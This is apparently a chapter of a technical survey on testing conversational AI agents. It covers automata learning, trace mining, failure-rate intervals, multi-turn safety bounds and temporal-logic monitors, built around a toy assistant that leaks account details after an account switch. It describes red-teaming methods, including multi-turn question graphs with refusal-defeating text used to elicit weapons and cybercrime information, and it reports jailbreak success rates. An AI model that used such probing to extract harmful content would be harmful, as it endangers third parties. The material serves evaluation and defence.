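Dana Angluin published L*, the best-known algorithm that chooses its own questions, in 1987. It relies on a teacher who can answer two types of question. In an output query, the learner asks how the system replies to a sequence of acts. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete state machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the teacher gives a counterexample, which is a sequence where the machine and the system differ. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the algorithm as a loop:

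1. Ask output queries until the answers define a state machine.
2. Submit that machine in an equivalence query.
3. Stop if it is right. Otherwise, use the counterexample to find new states and start again.

Suppose the account assistant has a new fault that occurs every time. It handles the first switch away from a verified account correctly, but after the second such switch it stops checking codes and discloses whatever the user asks for. The learner keeps a table of the assistant's replies after different histories. The assistant always confirms c (give the code) and s (switch accounts), so the learner can distinguish states only by the reply to a (ask for details).

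| Conversation so far | Reply to a |
|---|---|
| none | refuses |
| a | refuses |
| s | refuses |
| c | discloses |
| c, a | discloses |
| c, c | discloses |
| c, s | refuses |

The learner treats histories with the same entry as one state, which gives two states, U and V. It has tried every act from both, so it can propose a complete machine, and this machine matches the six correct transitions of the original account example. The learner held the same five conversations that Chow's method uses as tests, but it recorded the replies instead of comparing them with expected ones.

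The teacher rejects this machine and gives the counterexample c, s, c, s, a, where the machine predicts a refusal and the assistant discloses. The learner now adds longer continuations from the end of that sequence as new columns. Each entry is the last reply:

| Conversation so far | a | s, a | c, s, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| c | discloses | refuses | refuses |
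| c, s | refuses | refuses | discloses |
| c, s, c | discloses | discloses | discloses |

All four rows differ, so the assistant has at least four states. Four turn out to be enough.

### Assumptions that fail for a chat model

The equivalence query is the hardest part to provide. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) notes that a teacher with perfect knowledge often doesn't exist for a black box, a system the tester can observe only from outside.

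Testers can use a finite set of tests instead. In this example, Chow's method produces 45 test conversations if it allows for two extra states, and one of them is the counterexample. If it allows for only one, it produces 15 conversations of at most four turns each, and the learner would have accepted the wrong machine. For a chat model, nobody knows how many extra states to allow.

L* also assumes that the same acts always get the same replies. With the original planted fault, the assistant discloses in one request out of five after a switch, so a learner that tries c, s, a once will propose one of two wrong machines. It records a refusal 80% of the time and proposes a machine with no fault. Otherwise, it records a disclosure and proposes a machine in which switching away from a verified account changes nothing. The learner could repeat every query and record frequencies, but it would then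 need many more conversations.

Finally, every query must start from the same state. Opening a new chat clears the transcript, but it doesn't undo changes to a database, and some assistants keep notes between chats. A tester who runs the target in a test environment can restore everything, but one who has only the chat window can't be sure that a new chat starts from the same state.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* says that a conversational target answers neither output queries nor equivalence queries. This is certainly true of equivalence queries, but a tester can approximate output queries by turning acts into messages and labelling the replies. Any labelling errors then enter the table.

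### Merging recorded conversations

The other approach learns from traces, or recorded conversations, without querying the assistant. Suppose we recorded three conversations with the account assistant: (s, a), (c, a) and (c, s, a). The algorithm first builds a prefix tree, in which every distinct beginning of a conversation has its own node. This tree has seven nodes, including the start. It reproduces the recordings perfectly but can't describe any other conversation.

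The algorithm then merges nodes that seem to represent the same situation. Different methods have different rules for this:

- k-Tails merges nodes that have the same possible continuations over the next k steps.
- Alergia merges nodes unless their continuations differ in frequency by more than chance would explain. The result is a Markov chain.
- The simplest rule merges nodes that end with the same label. This gives a directly-follows graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that Y came immediately after X in at least one trace.

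In the account example, (s) and (c, s) both end with a confirmed switch, so the simplest rule merges them and hides the original fault, as state U did. Alergia can keep them apart, but it needs a lot of data. With its standard test at the 5% level, two nodes visited n times each stay separate only if some frequency differs by more than about 2.72/√n. Alergia would need about 185 visits to each node to detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

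Recorded traces also contain only examples of what can happen, so a machine with one state that allows everything would fit any set of recordings. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that positive examples alone can't, in general, identify the right machine. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found in *Automata from Agent Traces* that one established merging method, EDSM, collapsed to a single state when given only positive examples.

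### AgentEval

AgentEval, which its developers first described in July 2026 and have since revised, gets its traces by talking to the target itself. It aims at workflow boundaries, points where an agent must check something before it continues, such as whether the user has confirmed a cancellation. It works in five steps:

1. **Explore.** One language model sets a goal for each new conversation, and another plays the user. The first few conversations ask what the agent can do, complete ordinary tasks and repeat an earlier request to see whether the agent handles it the same way. After that, the planning model picks behaviour that the traces don't yet cover well.
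2. **Label.** A language model reads all the traces, writes a shared list of labels and applies them. "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" get the same label.
3. **Build the graph.** Each label for the agent's replies becomes a node. Arrows show which replies directly followed which, and what the user did in between.
4. **Write tests.** For a chosen node, a language model writes a test that follows a recorded route to that node and then changes one user action. (The first version also targeted arrows.)
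5. **Run and judge.** A simulated user carries out each test in a new conversation. A separate model reads only the conversation and decides whether the agent passed or failed, or whether the result is inconclusive.

For example, an airline agent finds a reservation, reports that the customer may cancel it and asks for confirmation. One boundary test has the user say yes before the agent has asked. Another has the user insist on a cancellation that the agent has just refused. AgentEval also writes functional tests, which replay ordinary tasks unchanged.

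The researchers tested AgentEval on four customer-service agents from the public benchmark τ³-bench. They compared it with three simpler ways of writing boundary tests. "Traces only" gives the language model the recorded conversations, "random turn" aims each test at a randomly drawn turn, and "graph as text" includes a written summary of the graph in the prompt. Another language model, the auditor, read the agents' source code and counted how many distinct boundaries the tests covered. The table shows averages over five repetitions. The last column shows the total number of test runs, across all four agents, in which manual checks confirmed a real fault.

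| Method | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking | Runs with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 6.4 |
| Random turn | 31.2 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 7.8 |
| Graph as text | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 4.2 |
| AgentEval | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 8.6 |

AgentEval covered the most boundaries for every agent, but in telecom its lead over "traces only" was 0.6, far less than the variation between repetitions. It also had the most runs with a confirmed fault, though "random turn" came close while covering many fewer boundaries. Confirmed faults are too rare here to rank the methods, so it isn't yet clear whether the graph also helps find more faults.

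In 3% to 7% of runs, AgentEval reported a failure although the agent had behaved correctly. This low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee high precision (the share of reported failures that are real), because most runs contain no fault. The researchers don't report precision, but their manual checks give an upper limit. The checks confirmed 43 of the 81 boundary runs that the auditor had labelled as real faults (53%) and 43 of the 69 functional runs (62%). Precision must be lower than these figures, because the totals exclude reports that the auditor had already rejected. A tester who uses AgentEval should therefore expect to reread every reported failure.

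It did better on planted faults. The judge detected an average of 74.3 of the 89 altered traces. The tests caught 28 of 32 agents with faulty instructions and 17 of 29 with faulty tools. Tool faults are harder to see from the conversation, and sometimes the agent itself detected a wrong value and transferred the customer to a person.

### Learning from earlier verdicts

Most of the same researchers published *AdaT²* in October 2026. It keeps AgentEval's exploration but replaces the graph with statements that each give one condition and the behaviour that should follow, for example that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. A language model extracts the statements from the agent's replies, since agents often explain a condition when they refuse a request.

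AdaT² writes some tests directly from statements. For others, it combines a statement with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as leaving out a required input. In one experiment, 126 statements gave 11,466 possible pairs, but the program could try at most 400. It selects pairs with Bayes-UCB, an algorithm for repeatedly choosing among options with unknown rewards. After trying an instruction, it updates its estimates of how often that instruction applies and how often the agent passes the resulting test.

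The program prefers instructions whose tests the agent passes. The researchers chose this because a failed test may be a bad test, and tests that the agent passed were more often valid. This preference could steer the program away from instructions that expose real faults, but it doesn't seem to have done much harm, since 10 of the 12 confirmed failures on the original agents came from the changed tests.

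To measure the gain, the researchers made eight faulty copies of the airline agent and eight of the retail agent, rewriting one passage of the policy in each. They compared AdaT² with their own re-implementation of AgentEval and with a language model that wrote tests directly from the traces.

| Method | Airline tests | Airline faults found | Retail tests | Retail faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
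| AdaT² | 300 | 8 of 8 | 276 | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval | 90 | 5 of 8 | 83 | 2 of 8 |
| Direct from traces | 126 | 6 of 8 | 83 | 1 of 8 |

AdaT² found the most faults, but it also had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, so the comparison can't show which method finds more with equal effort.

Learning from verdicts seems to contribute little. AdaT² needed about 52 attempts to write 50 changed tests for the airline agent and about 53 for the retail agent. Random selection needed 23 and 18 more. A version that started with the same preferences but never updated them needed only three more attempts than AdaT² for the airline agent and one fewer for the retail agent, so most of the saving came from the initial preferences. Without updating, the share of valid airline tests was eight percentage points lower, so updating may have improved quality, but each version had only three runs.

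### How much a small machine can predict

AgentEval's graph records only the agent's last reply, which may seem like too little context. Cho and colleagues tested nearly the same method on twelve public datasets of agent traces from coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks. They took most labels from the agents' tool calls and commands.

Their machines have between 7 and 43 states. The method creates one state per label plus a starting state, so a tester who uses fewer labels gets a smaller machine whatever the agent does. How well the machines fit new traces is more informative than their size. On every dataset, they could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out traces, and on the eight real datasets with outcome labels, they rejected at least 99.9% of traces with shuffled steps. They rejected only 61% to 98% of traces with one step deleted. This weakness matters for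 red-teaming because an agent that skips an identity check produces a trace with a missing step.

Next, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini predict the agent's next action on eight datasets. They gave it either probabilities and likely continuations from the machine or summaries of successful runs from an existing method, Agent Workflow Memory. Predictions were more accurate with the machine on all eight datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points, with accuracies from 45.6% to 100%. The way the machine was described mattered a great deal on the retail dataset, where a full description scored 52.2%, slightly below the 52.9% for the summaries, and a shorter one scored 65.1%. The researchers chose the shorter version using that same dataset, so the retail result somewhat overstates the machine's advantage.

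They also trained a classifier to predict which runs would fail, using features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. They measured its performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5. On runs it hadn't seen, the classifier scored 0.941 for telecom agents, 0.903 for a web-browsing dataset and 0.799 for a coding agent. An early-warning version that stopped runs partway did less well. On the coding agent, where 84% of runs failed, flagging every run scored slightly higher on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall (0.914 against 0.904).

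### Letting a language model choose the labels

Tool calls can be labelled by tool name, but ordinary replies have no such ready-made labels. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the labels. The model proposes categories for the agent's actions and observations, merges those that mean the same thing, and assigns every recorded step to a pair of categories. Alergia then learns a Markov chain from the labelled traces. It compares what happens next in each situation, so unlike a directly-follows graph, it can assign situations with the same label to different states.

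They tried this on an agent that tests computer security, running it 20 times on each of 12 practice machines. To test whether the chains contained useful information, they had software track a small language model's progress through the relevant chain and suggest one next step at a time. The small model succeeded in 23 of 60 runs with these suggestions, 7 of 60 with a summary of the most common successful path instead, and 1 of 60 without help.

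The chains clearly captured something about how to complete the task, but this doesn't show that the categories would suit a red-teamer, who needs them to preserve the distinctions the rule depends on. In the account example, a language model might reasonably put every message containing a correct code under "gives code", even if the code is for the wrong account. No merging algorithm could then reliably separate the two cases.

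### Descriptive and normative models

A hand-written state machine can specify what the target should do, but one learned from the target only describes what the target does. Even a perfectly accurate learned machine can therefore hide a violation by recording it as ordinary behavior.

In the four-state machine that L* learned, for example, the fourth state begins after c, s, c, when the user has just given the code for the current account and the assistant is allowed to disclose details. After another switch, the assistant must not disclose anything until it receives a new code. This faulty assistant discloses in both situations, so L* correctly treats them as the same state. The learned machine predicts every reply but does not distinguish permitted disclosures from forbidden ones. The tester has to separately record whether the user has verified the current account, and needs a rule from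 outside the machine to judge the result.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* also concludes that a mined model can guide test generation but can't be used to judge correctness. As with the test generator CTG, the problem can return if the expected answers also come from the target. AgentEval's functional tests take theirs from the agent's earlier replies. AdaT² treats the conditions in the agent's replies as correct, which is reasonable only if the agent usually follows its policy. Cho and colleagues built their machine from both failed and successful runs, and whether it could replay a trace didn't predict whether the run had failed (AUROC of about 0.5).

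Descriptive models are more useful for comparing versions. If a tester has checked that the current assistant behaves correctly, a learned machine can show what changed after an update. The planted-fault experiment with AdaT² was this kind of comparison, since the researchers took tests generated from the original agents and ran them on altered copies.

A model learned from traces leaves out any behaviour that never occurs in them. Cho and colleagues calculate that if each of a coding agent's 51 transitions appears in at least 1% of traces, 693 traces are enough to see them all with 95% probability. The calculation doesn't cover transitions that ordinary conversations almost never reach, which are often the ones a red-teamer wants to find.

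Their method also removes noise by dropping most transitions that occur only once in the data. Suppose that in one recorded conversation in ten, the user asks for details just after switching from a verified account, and the assistant wrongly discloses them in a fifth of those cases. Each conversation then has a 2% chance of containing the fault. Across 50 conversations, the chance of recording the fault at least once is about 64%, but the chance of recording it at least twice is only 26%. A red-teamer should therefore keep these one-off transitions and test them again.

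A tester can still use a learned graph to find some of its gaps. AgentEval's graph of the airline agent has 46 nodes and only 54 arrows, little more than one arrow out of each node on average. For each node, the tester can go through a hand-written list of user acts, such as giving the wrong code or changing the subject, and note every act that nobody has tried there. This produces new tests for each situation already in the graph, but it can't reveal a node that no conversation has reached.

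## Estimating how often a conversation ends in failure

In state W, after a switch away from a verified account, the account assistant wrongly discloses details in one request out of five. The share of conversations in which it breaks the rule is different, because many never reach that situation. To calculate that share, a tester also needs to know how often users take each action, and can then assign a probability to every transition.

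### A random user and a directed one

Suppose a user picks each message at random, asking for details (a) with probability 0.5, giving the code (c) with probability 0.3 and switching accounts (s) with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, though a tester could try to take them from real users. In W, the user asks for details half the time, so the conversation moves to the violation state X with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The same reasoning gives every other entry:

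| From | to U | to V | to W | to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

X leads only to itself (it is an "absorbing" state) because the assistant can't take back a disclosure. Multiplying each state's probability by the entries in its row, then adding up the results for each destination, gives the probabilities one turn later. After two turns, for example, the conversation is in W with probability 0.06, so the chance of a violation on the third turn is 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006.

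| After turn | U | V | W | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 49% | 45% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 12.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 57.5% | 22.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 53.2% | 27.5% | 16.5% |

So the chance of a violation is 0.6% by turn 3 and 3.7% by turn 5. A tester who sends c, s, a on purpose will see a violation 20% of the time. The turn 3 figure is lower because the random user chooses c, s, a in the first three turns with probability only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, and no other three-turn conversation can expose the fault. The chance of a violation by turn 3 is therefore 20% of 3%, or 0.6%.

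To check whether an update has reduced the fault, a developer should use the 20% figure, because it depends only on the assistant. To predict how many of next month's conversations will contain a violation, the developer needs a figure like 0.6% or 3.7%, which also depends on what users do and how long they stay. Neither of the low figures estimates the risk from someone who knows about the fault and tries to trigger it.

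If the random user never left, a violation would eventually be certain, after 33 turns on average.

### Do real conversations fit a Markov chain?

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a chain with an absorbing violation state to model 357 traces of an AI agent doing 40 simulated office and programming tasks. It gives each step one of five risk levels, from safe to violated, based on how sensitive the data was, how powerful the tools were and whether the agent's actions were reversible. It estimates the transition probabilities from 285 of the traces.

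The chance of a violation within five steps was, oddly, higher from "mild", the second-lowest level (46.3%), than from "critical", two levels above it (29.5%). This was because mild steps were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every trace ended in a violation. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each type of task, the chance from "mild" rose to 85.1% in communication tasks, while in system administration and debugging the chance was below 5% from every level. Like the three-state account machine, the pooled chain gave the same label to situations that lead to different behaviour.

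A statistical test also rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. Adding the previous level raised the accuracy of next-level predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%. Even so, an alarm built on the separate chains caught 36 of 38 violations in the remaining traces, with four false alarms in 34 safe traces.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows because their chain has no state for finishing the task. In their own data, 86 of the 90 system administration traces ended without a violation.

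He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked whether a chain could predict how accuracy changes when a user keeps questioning a model's answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions and then repeated a remark, such as "Think again" or "Are you sure?", up to nine times without adding information. In some experiments they also reworded the question each time.

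Their chain has two states, correct and incorrect. Let e be the probability that a correct answer becomes incorrect on the next turn, and r the probability that an incorrect answer becomes correct. If the accuracy is now A, then on the next turn it will be

(1 − e) × A + r × (1 − A)

and in the long run it settles at r / (e + r), wherever it started. With e = 0.15 and r = 0.05, for instance, a model that starts at 40% falls to 37% after one remark and eventually to 25%.

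He and colleagues estimated e and r from 80% of the questions and predicted the accuracy on the rest. They highlight four comparisons, in percentage points:

| Model and remark | Largest fall in accuracy | Prediction error on the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, "Think again" | 5.7 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "Think again" | 10.6 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4o, "Are you sure?" and rewording | 2.5 | 0.11 |
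| Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Are you sure?" and rewording | 9.7 | 3.99 |

The paper describes all four predictions as close matches. That's fair for the two GPT models, but the errors for the other two models are more than a third of the fall that the chain was supposed to predict. The study has no error bars, and all four models are now old.

Predicting average accuracy is also easier than predicting how many answers ever go wrong. With e = 0.15, the chain implies that 77% of initially correct answers will become incorrect at least once in nine remarks. If the model's answers change on only a small group of questions, the real share could be much lower, even with the same average accuracy on every turn. The share that ever go wrong is the relevant measure when the failure is a disclosure of account details.

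### From a count of failures to an interval

A tester can also estimate a failure rate without fitting a chain, by running randomly drawn conversations and counting failures. The rate may still be above zero if none of 50 conversations fails.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, gives a range of rates that fit the count. Its upper limit is the rate at which a tester would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing so few failures. Its lower limit is the rate at which the tester would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing so many. With no failures in 50 conversations, the upper limit p satisfies

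(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 7.1%. With 5 failures in 50, the observed rate is 10% and the interval runs from about 3.3% to 21.8%. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

To bring the upper limit below 1%, a tester needs 368 conversations without a single failure.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent draws from one distribution and that the tester decided in advance how many to run, so it isn't valid if the tester keeps going until the result looks good.

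In the account example, 50 five-turn conversations with the random user have about a 15% chance of containing no violations. In that case, the tester would report an interval of 0% to 7.1%, which includes the true rate of 3.7%. Fifty runs of c, s, a would typically give about ten violations and an interval of 10.0% to 33.7%. Each interval is valid only for the kind of conversation the tester sampled.

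### C3LLM

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, used this interval to put bounds on how often chat models reveal dangerous information over a whole conversation. Wang and colleagues presented their framework, C3LLM, at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It works as follows:

1. Take a harmful question from a public benchmark. The main experiments used 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, and each one defines a scenario.
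2. Have language models write related but less harmful questions, and keep 100 of them. Each becomes a node in a graph.
3. Connect two questions if a standard measure of similarity in meaning puts them between 0.4 and 0.8, so that neighbours are related but aren't near copies.
4. Draw a conversation of five different questions from the graph and put them to the target in order.
5. Ask a judge, GPT-4o, whether any reply reveals the harmful information. One such reply is enough for the conversation to count as a failure.
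6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are 50 conversations, and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval.

Wang and colleagues drew conversations in four ways. The random method picks any five questions and extends about a fifth of them with text meant to defeat refusals. The path method makes each question a neighbour of the one before. A second path method also requires the last question to be close to the harmful one. The adaptive method also moves between neighbours, but which neighbour comes next depends on whether the target refused the previous question.

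All four are Markov processes, but the state has to include both the current question and the set of questions already used, because no question may appear twice.

With the random method, one scenario allows about nine billion sequences of five questions, before any text is added. Fifty draws are still enough to calculate an interval for the failure rate, because the interval's width depends on the number of draws and failures, not on the number of possible conversations.

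The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025. These are the results for cybercrime, in percent:

| Model | Random | Path | Path with fixed end | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
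| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |

Each entry gives the median lower and median upper limits across the 40 scenarios, so it describes a typical scenario and isn't a 95% interval for cybercrime as a whole. The differences between the safest and least safe models are far too large to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues argue that their method finds risks that a fixed set of test conversations misses. For comparison, they arranged each scenario's 100 questions into 20 fixed conversations. The cybercrime tests covered 160 combinations of scenario and sampling method per model. The certified lower limit exceeded the fixed conversations' failure rate by more than five percentage points in 38 combinations for Mistral Large, 16 for Claude Sonnet 4 and none for Nova Premier. Because a lower limit is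 cautious, exceeding the fixed rate at all is notable. But counting only the cases where the limit was higher can't show that fixed conversations underestimate the failure rate on average.

### What a certified bound covers

The word "certified" suggests a property of the model, but the bound holds only for the chosen distribution of conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the random method, while DeepSeek-R1 did worst with it. A tester who used only that method would see a much larger gap between the two models than one who used the adaptive method. (The random method differs from the others in two ways, the order of the questions and the added text, so the table can't show which of them matters.)

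None of these distributions resembles ordinary use, because every question in a graph relates to something harmful. It would be badly wrong to conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 reveals dangerous information in at least a fifth of its conversations.

With the adaptive method, even the distribution differs between models, because a model that often refuses gets different questions from one that seldom does. The bounds then compare how models perform against the same strategy, which may be what a red-teamer wants, but they don't compare the models on the same questions.

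The bound also depends on the judge, because each interval estimates how often GPT-4o would label a conversation a failure. Running more conversations narrows the interval but does not correct the judge's mistakes.

Anyone who publishes such a bound should therefore publish the distribution with it, in a form that others can check. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program contains a graph, rules for drawing random pieces of it and templates that turn each piece into a prompt. Running the program produces independent prompts, and the software computes an interval from the results. Chaudhary also worked on C3LLM, and she and her colleagues rewrote its path method as a Lumos program. They used the language for different kinds of tests too, such as whether a model that interprets images gives safe driving advice. For right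 turns in the rain, Qwen-VL gave unsafe or incorrect advice at least 90% of the time.

The main advantage of Lumos is that it keeps all the assumptions in one place. With an ordinary test script, a reader has to search the code to learn how often each kind of conversation came up, and a bug can make the draws dependent without anyone noticing. Lumos ensures that the draws are independent, but the programmer still has to choose a distribution worth testing.

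### Multiplying over many turns

C3LLM's main results are for conversations of five questions, and they don't give a rate for conversations of fifty. It is tempting to measure the safety of a single turn and multiply. If each turn is safe with probability 0.95, ten turns are all safe with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 40% of ten-turn conversations would contain a failure.

This is exact if 0.95 is the chance of a safe reply given that every earlier reply was safe. Testers often have only an average, such as 5% of replies being unsafe on each turn. As with labelling errors, the result then depends on how the failures cluster, and the share of ten-turn conversations with a failure could be from 5% to 50%. The higher figure is the union bound, the sum of the risks of all ten turns. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, uses this bound to explain how small risks can accumulate.

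Real failures cluster within conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. If turns were independent, about 87% of conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply, but only 71.6% did. Part of the clustering must come from pooling very different models, since the share of safe first replies followed by an unsafe one ranged from 24.4% to 96.2% across models.

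Multiplication can also give a guarantee if 0.95 is the lowest probability of a safe turn across every safe situation and every message the user might send. Ten turns are then all safe with probability at least 0.60, whether or not the turns are independent. However, the guarantee may be very weak. In the account example, the worst turn is a request in W, which is safe with probability 0.8, so multiplying over five turns gives 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. But a user needs two turns to reach W, so even the user's most effective five-turn attack leaves the assistant safe with probability 0.51. With the random user, the probability is 0.96.

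### An attempt at a tighter bound

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (August 2026), Liu, Chong and colleagues try to improve on plain multiplication in two ways.

They first divide conversations into "modes", which are clusters of similar conversations, and use one worst-case figure for turns that stay in a mode and another for turns that move between modes. If we treat the states of the account example as modes, the two turns needed to reach W are always safe and the other three are each safe with probability 0.8. That gives 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, which exactly matches the result for the best plan.

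Their own illustration is less convincing. It has 20 turns, of which 17 stay in a mode and are 98% safe, while three move between modes and are 70% safe:

0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24

The comparison figure, 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, comes from plain multiplication and assumes that the worst turn is 90% safe, but some turns are only 70% safe. The method's own bound assumes that the attacker changes mode only three times, although changing mode is the attacker's best move. If the attacker changes mode on every turn, the bound drops to 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. The method therefore helps only if something prevents frequent changes, as the code requirement does in the account example.

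The second idea is "safety persistence". Liu and colleagues treat each conversation as being some distance from the unsafe region. Suppose that, from any safe situation and against any permitted attack, the next turn has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping a given fraction of that distance. Then k turns are all safe with probability at least βᵏ. They say that this bound is better than plain multiplication whenever β is greater than p, the worst-case probability that a single turn is safe.

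By the paper's definition, β can't be greater than p, because a turn that is safe and also keeps its distance is at most as likely as a turn that is merely safe. The paper reports a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78 for LLaMA-2, a difference that can only come from how the two numbers were estimated.

Their final bound combines both ideas and has a similar problem. Their proof replaces one factor in the mode-based bound with a smaller or equal one, so the combined bound can't be higher than the mode-based bound. Yet for five turns they report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the mode-based one.

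The experiments don't settle the matter. With GPT-4o, for example, the certified lower bound on safety over five turns was 55%, and the model stayed safe in 78% of conversations under the stronger of two attacks. Liu and colleagues count this as confirmation because the observed safety was above the bound. But it was also above the bound from plain multiplication, and would be above any bound that is low enough. The formal guarantee also covers only attackers who change up to five characters in a given message, while real users can write whatever they like.

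### How much effort a failure takes

Every rate so far depends on an assumed user. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, write the full risk as a sum over all users, conversations and outputs of

P(user) × P(conversation | user) × P(output | conversation, user) × harm(output)

They consider this sum practically impossible to estimate and instead propose two measures of how much effort a user needs to obtain a harmful output.

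Conversational length is the total length of the user's messages. "What is the capital of France?" followed by "What is its population?" comes to 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits per character.

Conversational complexity is the amount of information in those messages, given the conversation so far. The formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a text, which no algorithm can compute in general. Burden and colleagues approximate it with a language model that assigns a probability to each message:

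complexity ≈ −log p(u₁) − log p(u₂ | history) − … − log p(uₙ | history)

A predictable message adds little, while a string of random characters adds a lot. The two measures can disagree, as in this comparison of three conversations that all led to the same harmful output:

| | One long message | One short, cryptic message | Two plain messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2,224 | 128 | 504 |
| Complexity, using GPT-2 | 354 | 108 | 103 |
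| Complexity, using LLaMA-2 | 352 | 134 | 115 |

The cryptic message takes the least effort if effort is measured by length, but the two plain messages take slightly less if it is measured by complexity. Complexity seems closer to what a tester should worry about, because almost anyone might type two plain messages, while few people would think of the cryptic one.

A complexity of b bits means that the language model would write those exact messages with probability 2⁻ᵇ. In the account example, the random user chooses c, s, a with probability 0.03, so this sequence of acts has a complexity of about 5.1 bits. With actual sentences, a complexity of 100 bits means a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for one particular wording, but thousands of paraphrases might cause the same failure. A tester can therefore use complexity to rank failures but can't convert it into a failure rate.

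The most useful figure for a harmful output would be the minimum length or complexity of any conversation that produces it. Testers know only the easiest conversation found so far, so further testing can lower their estimate but not raise it. The definition also assumes that the target gives the same output every time a conversation is run. The conversation c, s, a would get the same score whether it exposed the fault once in five runs or once in five hundred, so a tester should report the failure probability next to the score.

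Burden and colleagues assume that shorter and simpler messages take the user less effort. They consider this reasonable for an average user but less reasonable for someone skilled at writing complex prompts. The assumption fails for anyone who copies a prompt from a website, since pasting a complex message takes no more effort than pasting a simple one.

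## Deciding whether a conversation broke a rule

A failure rate is only as reliable as the oracle, the person or program that decides whether each conversation passed. Building a good oracle is often harder than producing the conversations, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem.

A judge can detect some failures, such as an insult to the user, from a single reply. Other failures depend on the order of events. In the account example, the same disclosure is correct after the code and a violation before it, so a judge that reads replies one at a time can't get both cases right. The tester has to write the rule in a form that can refer to earlier turns, since a state machine learned from the target can't serve as the standard.

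### A rule written with "since"

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Past-time temporal logic refers only to the current turn and earlier ones, so a program can evaluate its formulas without waiting for later turns.

In words, the account rule is that whenever the assistant discloses details, the user has given a correct code and no account switch has happened since. For each turn, the tester needs three true-or-false facts:

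- c: the user gives the correct code for the account that is open when the assistant replies;
- s: the conversation switches to another account;
- d: the assistant discloses account details.

"p since q" is true now if q was true at some turn up to now and p has been true at every turn after that one. The rule becomes

always (d → ((not s) since c))

where the arrow means "implies".

A program can check this without rereading the transcript. "p since q" is true now in exactly two cases: either q is true now, or p is true now and "p since q" was already true one turn ago. If vₜ is the value of "(not s) since c" at turn t, then

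vₜ = cₜ or (vₜ₋₁ and not sₜ)

and v₀ is false, because nobody has given a code before the conversation starts. The target breaks the rule at turn t if dₜ is true and vₜ is false. A program that checks a rule this way is called a monitor, and this one has to remember only a single bit, v. On the path c, s, a, when the planted fault appears, it gives:

| Turn | User act | Target's reply | c | s | d | v | Verdict |
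|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | confirms | true | false | false | true | no violation |
| 2 | s | confirms | false | true | false | false | no violation |
| 3 | a | discloses | false | false | true | false | violation |

If the assistant had refused on turn 3, d would have been false and the conversation would have passed.

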